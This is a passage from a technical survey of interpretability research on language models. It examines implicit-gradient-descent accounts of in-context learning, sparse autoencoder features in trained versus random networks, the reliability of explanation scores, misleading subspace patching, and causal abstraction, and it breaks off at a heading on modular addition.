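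A full model leaves even more freedom in choosing the updates. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to current architectures such as Gemma and Llama. They note that infinitely many updates would give the same output, and that in theory updating the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the entire prompt. They spread the updates over all the layers to keep each one small. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine where in the model the supposed learning takes place.

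Goldwaser and colleagues tested their updates on versions of Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The updated model, without the prompt, produced almost exactly the same logits as the original model with it. To calculate the updates, the researchers ran the original model on the full prompt, recorded the output of every layer, and repeated this for each new token. The close match confirms that their algebra and code are correct, but it was almost guaranteed because they calculated the updates from the outputs the updates were meant to reproduce.

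A single update that worked for many tokens would be a stronger result, because it could be tested on new tokens and fail. Goldwaser and colleagues cite a 2025 attempt by Mazzawi and colleagues to combine the temporary updates into a reusable one.

### When any change counts as descent

Dherin and colleagues also connect their updates to gradient descent. They imagine the prompt arriving one token at a time. Each new token slightly changes the attention output, and therefore ΔW, which gives a sequence of weight matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. They show that each step in this sequence is a gradient descent step on some loss, with a learning rate of 1/‖a‖².

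The loss differs at each step and depends on the change it is supposed to explain. Suppose a single weight goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4. With a learning rate of 1, the first change is a step of gradient descent on the loss −2w, whose slope is −2, and the second is a step on the loss w, whose slope is 1. One could describe any sequence of numbers this way, including the daily price of a share. Neither loss measures an error or has a minimum for the weight to approach.

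Dherin and colleagues themselves note that any sequence of updates can be written as gradient steps. They say the substance of their claim is the particular form of the updates, which their formula derives from the prompt. This makes the claim more precise, but that form comes from a and a′, the attention outputs without and with the prompt. Explaining why the updates are useful still requires explaining how a trained attention layer gets from a to a′.

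Dherin and colleagues' experiments don't fill this gap. They trained a small transformer on linear regression. Each prompt contained inputs and outputs of a new linear function, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. As the prompt grew, each extra example changed ΔW by less, which they compare to gradient descent converging. However, attention averages over the tokens it reads, and adding one item changes an average of fifty less than an average of two. They also found that the error fell in a similar way when they fine-tuned the feed-forward layer on the same examples, but two successful learning methods could easily have similar error curves without working alike.

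### Trained weights that match a construction

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made a claim that could have turned out to be false. They too worked with linear attention and regression, but they specified in advance which weights would make the layer perform gradient descent on the task's actual error, and then checked whether training produced those weights.

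In this construction, each token contains an input x and its target y. The key and query matrices copy only x. The value matrix computes the error of a linear model on that example. Attention then sums the error times the input over all the examples, which is one step of gradient descent on the squared error.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. A linear model that starts with a weight of 0 has errors of 2 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient descent step averaged over the two examples raises the weight by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 becomes 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6. The attention layer computes the same prediction without storing a new weight: 0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 3.

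Von Oswald and colleagues use the same regrouping as Dai and colleagues, but they also require the values to be errors, and most weights do not satisfy this requirement. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples, and its weights matched the construction once they corrected for one scaling factor. The correction is legitimate because doubling one product of matrices and halving the other leaves the layer's output unchanged.

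A layer whose weights were the average of the trained and constructed weights performed as well as either layer. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse by the same amount. These matching errors are particularly good evidence, since few of the many methods that could find the right answers would make the same mistakes.

The match is so close partly because a single linear attention layer can implement few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do, so training could be expected to reach this solution. The match is still a fact about what the network learned, because an untrained layer would not implement the gradient step.

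The match is weaker in larger networks. Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour with a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at each step. For five layers, however, they had to fit ten extra numbers, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked reliably. Networks with a softmax also learned the tasks, but matched the construction less well. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) offers a competing description based on second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and can converge much faster than plain gradient descent.

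Deutch and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" has two meanings in this debate. Von Oswald and colleagues mean that the prompt trains a small linear model whose gradient a single transformer layer can compute, whereas Dai and colleagues mean that it trains the transformer itself, whose gradient is far more complicated. Evidence for the first claim therefore lends little support to the second. Von Oswald and colleagues conjecture that language models learn in context in a similar way, but they acknowledge that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

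The dual form of linear attention and the rank-one update are both algebraic identities. The similarity scores for attention outputs are partly an artifact of rescaling. The remaining similarity also appears in untrained networks, so it is best classed as a generic consequence of giving one network the same examples in two ways. The trained model's higher attention-weight scores on three datasets may reflect something it learned, but they don't identify a mechanism. Gradient descent in a single linear attention layer trained on regression, however, is a specific mechanism. Dherin and colleagues still think transformers learn in context through implicit weight updates. Deutch and colleagues find little evidence that a prompt fine-tunes the model itself, but they leave open a weaker version of the claim.

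## Sparse autoencoder features in trained and random networks

Deutch and colleagues found that networks with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt, still did well on a score meant to detect such learning. Researchers have found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are among the most popular tools for finding concepts inside language models. Features from networks with random weights scored about as well as features from trained networks.

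### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected the cause was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activation vectors. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time.

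A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Engels and colleagues used to find the circle of weekdays, tries to recover those directions. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. One half of the autoencoder, the *encoder*, calculates each fᵢ(x) by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant, and replacing negative results with zero. The other half, the *decoder*, holds the directions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions.

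Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduce x exactly, but the total activity is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. Many newer autoencoders also limit the number of active features directly. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep only the k most active.

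Researchers usually interpret the resulting features as concepts that the network uses, but this training depends only on the activation vectors, not on what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. They wanted to explain both when a feature is active and how it affects later layers, but the most common scores only test explanations of when it is active.

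### Scoring explanations automatically

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use language models instead. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation, such as "legal terms". A second model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity in other passages, and researchers average the results over many features.

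In *simulation*, the second model predicts the activity at every token, which takes a lot of compute, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. In *detection*, the model only has to decide whether a passage activates the feature at all. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. For the "legal terms" feature, it should accept a passage with "plaintiff" marked and reject one with "lunch" marked. Researchers often report the probability that the model rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

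### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether these scores depend on what a network has learned. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on layers throughout each model, with 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions and 32 features active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 random features from each autoencoder, mostly by fuzzing. The comparison covered five versions of each model:

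| Version | What remains of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Random, with trained token vectors | The vectors for input and output tokens, and the mean and variance of every other weight matrix |
| Fully random | Only the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Before training | Nothing; these are Pythia's original starting weights |
| Noise control | All the weights after the token vectors, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

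In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed activity from the random networks about as well as activity from the trained one. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions had relatively low fuzzing scores, but their gap with the trained version narrowed in larger models.

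A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most, added up its activity on each distinct token, and calculated the entropy of that distribution. A feature that responds only to "span" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In random models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

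Heap and colleagues suggest that trained networks develop more abstract features and that the usual scores do not detect this. An abstract feature should respond to many different tokens, which gives it high entropy, and still have an explanation that predicts when it is active. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer even though its explanations were no better than chance.

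### Why random networks have readable features

Text is sparse before any network processes it. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and a topic such as tax law comes up in only a few passages. A transformer with random weights still gives every token a fixed vector, nearly perpendicular to the others, as the untrained version of BERT did. A feature whose direction matches the vector for "span" therefore responds strongly to that token and hardly at all to others, which makes it very easy to explain even though the network has learned nothing.

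Multiplying by a random matrix doesn't remove this structure. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a long list of activities, nearly all zero. A layer with weights W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is unchanged, so the same few features are active. This holds for any W, trained or not, although some choices of W would make the features harder to recover.

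Random networks with nonlinear layers may add sparseness as well as preserve it. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise into small untrained networks, the outputs were fairly sparse. The researchers did not determine whether adding or preserving sparseness matters more in transformers. But sparseness that a network creates from noise would not make its features correspond to anything in the text. The noise control changes only the link between tokens and their vectors, and this was enough to reduce the fuzzing score to chance.

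This explanation may not apply to other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which used autoencoders and found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to sparse patterns in the input.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

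Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder instead. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines, none of which is entirely random:

| Baseline | What is random | What training still determines |
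|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every feature's direction | When each feature is active, and how strongly |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Every feature's starting direction, with which its final direction must have a cosine of at least 0.8 | When each feature is active and how strongly, and its direction within this limit |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine which inputs activate each feature | The threshold for activity, and every feature's direction |

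Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy in identifying which of 100 passages activate a feature, when half of them do. *Sparse probing* trains a probe on the one feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. *Causal editing* tries to change one fact without changing others, such as the country Paris is in but not the language spoken there. The researchers copy the activity of selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and use training to choose those features.

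These figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder achieved 0.87 and 0.73, and the frozen decoder achieved 0.69. The results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, show that no baseline did well on everything:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
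| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on other layers and on Llama-3-8B, with three runs of each autoencoder. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30, so "match" is too strong a word. But the frozen encoder did much better at probing than the 0.50 expected from guessing, because some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any concept.

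The interpretability result is less surprising than it looks, because the interpretability score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and the soft-frozen baseline has a fully trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better test, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7.

The limit on the soft-frozen decoder is also looser than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above the average for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but 0.6 may be enough. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score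 fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

They have stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. They built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

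### Are the scores at fault?

Heap and colleagues say that aggregate scores are not enough evidence of learned computation, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods. Neither group concludes that autoencoders find nothing worthwhile.

Critics also attributed the first study's result to its interpretability scores. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one contributor would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are qualitatively much worse. Another pointed out that many of these features respond to a single token, the easiest kind to explain. The discussion also quotes a 2023 control in which Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model with random weights. They too found many single-token features, but could not make much sense of the others. According to Heap and colleagues, interpretability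 scores in the 2023 study did distinguish trained from random networks.

Several studies in 2026 examined the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random sample of passages, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. Fuzzing was the least reliable of the four scores they tested. When only the wording changed, stable differences between features accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores. Average scores were much steadier. Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 features, so this problem does not explain their result.

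In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found another weakness of fuzzing, which is that the number of marked tokens can reveal whether a passage activated the feature. The evidence came from scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. For GPT-2, passages that activated a feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that ignored the explanation and counted the marks had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. That rule needed to know how many marks the non-activating passages had. A rule without this information was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new features (0.902 versus 0.844).

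Chen found no sign that the language models themselves were counting marks, and does not claim that published rankings are wrong. On passages without such cues, another scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activity when given the correct explanation, and 0.01 when given one for a different feature. The explanations therefore carry information. The noise control of Heap and colleagues also suggests that their scorer did not rely on marks, because marks could have raised the control's score above chance too.

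In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders. On two of the tests, autoencoders could score worse the longer they trained. On artificial data, one of these tests, spurious correlation removal, also ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Chanin could not check automated interpretability scores this way because the artificial features had no meaning for a language model to describe.

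Sparse probing was more reliable, but Chanin estimated that a difference of less than 0.035 between two single runs could be noise when the probe uses one feature. Korznikov and colleagues reported scores of 0.69 and 0.72, which differ by less than that. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test may still be too insensitive to tell the two autoencoders apart. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, can detect differences of about 0.004.

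Some features can become less dependable as reconstruction improves. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Raising the number of active features in TopK autoencoders from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the probability that a rare feature stayed active fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids the effect of badly written explanations by using none. People saw five passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to find the one that did not. They succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and a language model's scores for individual features agreed closely with theirs. But a feature that responds to one token would pass easily, so features from random networks could also score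 well on this test.

Some strange features come from the autoencoder's training objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that no optimal feature is active only when another feature is active. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and represents a dog as their sum. Separate features for the two directions have a total activity of 2, but a single feature along the sum has an activity of only √2 (about 1.41). The penalty on total activity therefore favours a "dog" feature that includes "animal", and an "animal" feature that stays inactive for dogs. A researcher who sees this might wrongly conclude that the network does not treat dogs as animals.

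### What a score would have to distinguish

A score used to support a claim about learned computation should be reliably higher for a trained network than for random versions of it that process the same text. Méloux and colleagues propose a hypothesis test for this. Researchers apply the whole method to B random networks, count how many score at least as high as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1 to get a p-value. If none of 19 random networks reaches the trained network's score, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Because random networks also have single-token features, the score would need to measure what a feature captures beyond the identity of the current token.

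An interpretability score should also separate a trained autoencoder from a random one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows that some scores can. On photographs with human labels, scores that match features to the labels were clearly lower for an untrained autoencoder than for a trained one, while two other scores barely changed and another rose.

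Even a feature that passes both tests may not affect the network's behaviour. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a description of the text that activates a feature can't specify what the feature changes in the model's computation. It proposes predicting a feature's effect from the model's weights, then checking the prediction by removing the feature. This check needs its own baseline, because the soft-frozen autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones at causal editing. The predicted effect should be larger or more specific than the effect of an equally strong change along a random direction.

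Random networks generically produce readable single-token features because each token has its own vector in a high-dimensional space. A linear layer preserves a sparse sum as a matter of algebra. The mark-counting rule's accuracy is an artifact, as are features that split or merge concepts only because the training penalty favours it. Features in trained networks may also include inherited structure and parts of specific mechanisms, but researchers cannot use interpretability scores to tell these apart. Defenders and critics of autoencoders largely agree on this, but disagree about how valuable the features are apart from their scores.

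## Interventions on subspaces that can mislead

Researchers usually answer the objection that a pattern is only geometry by changing the pattern and watching the network's output, as in the experiments on the circle of weekdays. This gives better evidence than a plot or a probe. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, changing activity along some direction can alter the output as expected even if the network never uses that direction. A search for directions with the right effect can easily find such a direction.

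### Patching along one direction

*Activation patching* means running a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If copying a layer's activation vector from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer "Paris" again, that layer probably carries information about the landmark.

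*Subspace patching* copies only part of the vector. For a direction v of length 1, it changes the activation vector h to

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v,

where h′ is the activation vector for the other input. The result matches h′ along v and matches h in every direction at right angles to v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how intervening on a subspace can mislead. The network maps a number x to the hidden vector (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁. It depends on h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so x reaches the output only through h₃.

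Take x = 1 and x′ = 5, with hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two vectors have components 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In general, the patched vector is

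((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is always x′. The patch switches the output completely without changing h₃.

This works because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *causally disconnected* and h₂ *dormant*. The patch uses the difference in h₁ to push h₂ to a value it never normally has. They proved that an equal mixture of the two directions gives the largest push, half the difference in h₁. The output switches completely only because h₂ has a weight of 2 in it.

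### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Language models have many such directions. Each feed-forward network in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix maps their activity into 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity therefore have no effect on later layers.

Makelov and colleagues searched for misleading directions in a task that Wang and colleagues had analysed in detail. In this task, the model should complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

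Makelov and colleagues searched for directions in the feed-forward network's hidden units and in the *residual stream*, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. They used *distributed alignment search*, a method by Geiger and colleagues that adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. Here, the desired effect was for the model to behave as if the two names were swapped. Makelov and colleagues measured the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

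| Activity replaced | Logit difference removed | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in the feed-forward units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the feed-forward units | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

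Replacing the activation along one direction in the feed-forward units had a large effect, but replacing the activations of all the units slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that cannot itself affect later layers. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the disconnected component made little difference, although the researchers could define that component only relative to the three main heads that use the signal.

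They then repeated the search in a feed-forward network with random weights, adding the effect of each patch to the real layer's output, and found a direction that removed even more of the logit difference. If a direction works equally well in a random layer, its effect reflects where the layer sits in the model and is hardly any evidence of what the layer learned. The residual-stream direction has better support. Its cosine with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive was 0.78, and the heads that Wang and colleagues identified as the source of the signal write to it.

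Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. This may explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change in the layer's weights, so an edit can succeed through a dormant direction. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores the fact.

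### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. They regard the directions as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that even a genuine direction can fail Makelov and colleagues' test.

Their example is h₃ in the three-unit network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. They calculate that a patch from 5 into 1 using only the second part gives an output of 1.8, so it keeps only 20 percent of the effect.

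However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the second part in this calculation is shorter than that. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test once its remaining part is scaled to length 1. The network has only one output, and every direction that affects that output leaves the same remaining part. So the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, and the example does not show whether it can in a language model.

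Wu and colleagues' more general point does not depend on the example. The directions along which inputs differ need not match the directions that affect later layers, so a genuine direction may well have a disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that rotating the axes of the three-unit network makes the supposedly misleading direction the one that carries x to the output, while the other two axes become disconnected and dormant. The network's behaviour does not determine which axes are correct, just as it does not determine the angles between token vectors. They reply that a language model has natural boundaries, because attention heads and feed-forward networks do different jobs. One could still say that the layer contains two strong signals that cancel out. But they expect misleading directions in nearly every feed-forward network between two communicating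 heads, and it would be surprising if all of those networks contained such signals. The result with random weights makes their interpretation more likely.

The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues consider switching 4.2 percent of predictions a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent removes about half the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that removes half the difference still matters.

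The experiment on facts is easier to criticise than the experiment on names, whose test sentences used new names and a new template. For facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

When Wu and colleagues ran their own search on the names task, patching in the residual stream switched about 70 percent of predictions, while patching in the feed-forward units switched 4 percent. The groups therefore agree on where the useful direction is. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the original article.

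### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends this kind of test from one property to an entire algorithm. An algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might compute a carry, which is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. Running the algorithm on 27 + 64 with the carry set to 0 gives 81 instead of 91. A network implements the algorithm in this sense if some part of its activity functions as the carry. Copying that part from the network's run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should make it answer 81, and copying it between runs on other pairs of sums should also produce the algorithm's answer. The share of pairs for which it does is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

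An intervention can target a subspace of the activations instead of a set of neurons. Researchers apply an invertible map to the activation vectors, swap some of the new coordinates, and reverse the map. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the map is a rotation, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible linear map.

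Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation vector.
- At every layer, some activation vector would lead to each possible output.
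- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Not every network meets the second and third conditions. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost always meet the second, and they cite evidence that language models usually meet the third.

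The proof treats the map as a look-up table. Suppose the map gives every sum a unique code and writes it into each new coordinate, so that 27 + 64 becomes (0.2764, 0.2764) and 18 + 11 becomes (0.1811, 0.1811). Swapping in the first coordinate from the second sum gives (0.1811, 0.2764), which no real input produces. This pair identifies both sums, so it determines the algorithm's answer, 81. The reverse map can therefore send the pair to any unused activation vector that makes the network output 81, even if the network never computes a carry. The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists, and they never run out because only countably many are in use.

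The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested random networks experimentally, using reversible neural networks as maps and training these maps to produce the algorithm's answers. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. A small random network reached over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy with the most complex map. On a version of the Mary-and-John task, randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached 100 percent.

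The largest Pythia model began to learn the names task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps did so only in the fully trained model. A powerful map can evidently do the task on its own, much as a probe with enough dimensions can fit random labels.

In practice, though, the maps were less powerful than the theorem allows. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first vector and does the rest in a single step, and no map got much above 50 percent accuracy for it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. On the names task, a map trained with one set of names also had low accuracy with another set, as one would expect of a look-up table. But it worked on new sentences with familiar names, so it had not simply memorised the training examples.

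### Several explanations for one small network

Even when a network does implement an algorithm, the tests may not identify it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different subsets of a network's parts, called *circuits*, could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also found several algorithms that matched the same network, sometimes with the same algorithm matching different subspaces of it.

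These explanations can conflict. For example, suppose a network decides whether exactly one of two statements is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but only the first includes a step that computes whether both statements are true. If both pass the test, we cannot tell from the test which steps the network takes.

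### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to decide before the search to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear maps, which cannot act as look-up tables for arbitrary combinations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. There is no agreed way to do this, and probing researchers argued for years about the same trade-off without resolving it.

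Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but the paper reports a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

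The reason is that a linear map can read one direction and write to another. Swapping one coordinate under a linear map changes h to

h + (a · (h′ − h)) b, where a · b = 1.

Under a rotation, a and b are the same vector, and the formula reduces to ordinary subspace patching. Suppose the first of two dimensions records gender and the second controls the verb. With a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 10), patching a gender difference of 1 moves the verb dimension by 10. With a rotation, patching between inputs that differ only in gender can move the verb dimension by at most half the gender difference.

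*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction clearly separates two groups of inputs, another controls the output, and each group is compact enough. Under stricter conditions, a suitable rotation also exists. The experiments used a rotation followed by an unconstrained linear map in only two dimensions. This was enough for the gender rule, but a rotation alone had a weaker effect.

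They also applied the method to the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where a researcher might easily believe the result. Rotations had failed to find a carry in this model, but the slightly freer map found one. When they removed the two dimensions it identified, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before and an average of 99.12 percent when they removed random pairs of dimensions instead. Other pathways could have compensated, so this does not prove that the model ignores those two dimensions. But they could also use the carry information to change sums by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

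A successful match therefore means more if the map also fails on a nonsensical rule and on a random network. Méloux and colleagues proposed the random-network comparison in their article on dead salmons. The map should also work for names or numbers absent from its training, and ordinary inputs should already lie in the regions the map assigns to them. Inputs met this last condition for the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, because moving any input to the region of the singular sentences produced a singular verb. For the gender rule, masculine and feminine sentences formed separate groups, but neither group lay in a region that produced plural verbs.

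Mathematical work may eventually give more precise restrictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from a match already known to be valid and examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it.

A match that depends on an unrestricted map follows generically from the theorem's weak conditions. The gender rule is an artifact of the search, and the carry in Llama probably is too. Makelov and colleagues would also call the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 an artifact, and the random-weight result supports them. Wu and colleagues doubt that the experiment found anything there, but they would call a confirmed case a real feature of the network. Both groups accept the direction in the residual stream, which is a good candidate for part of a specific mechanism because researchers have identified the heads that write to it and the heads that read it.

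## Modular addition: a circuit with content beyond its geometry

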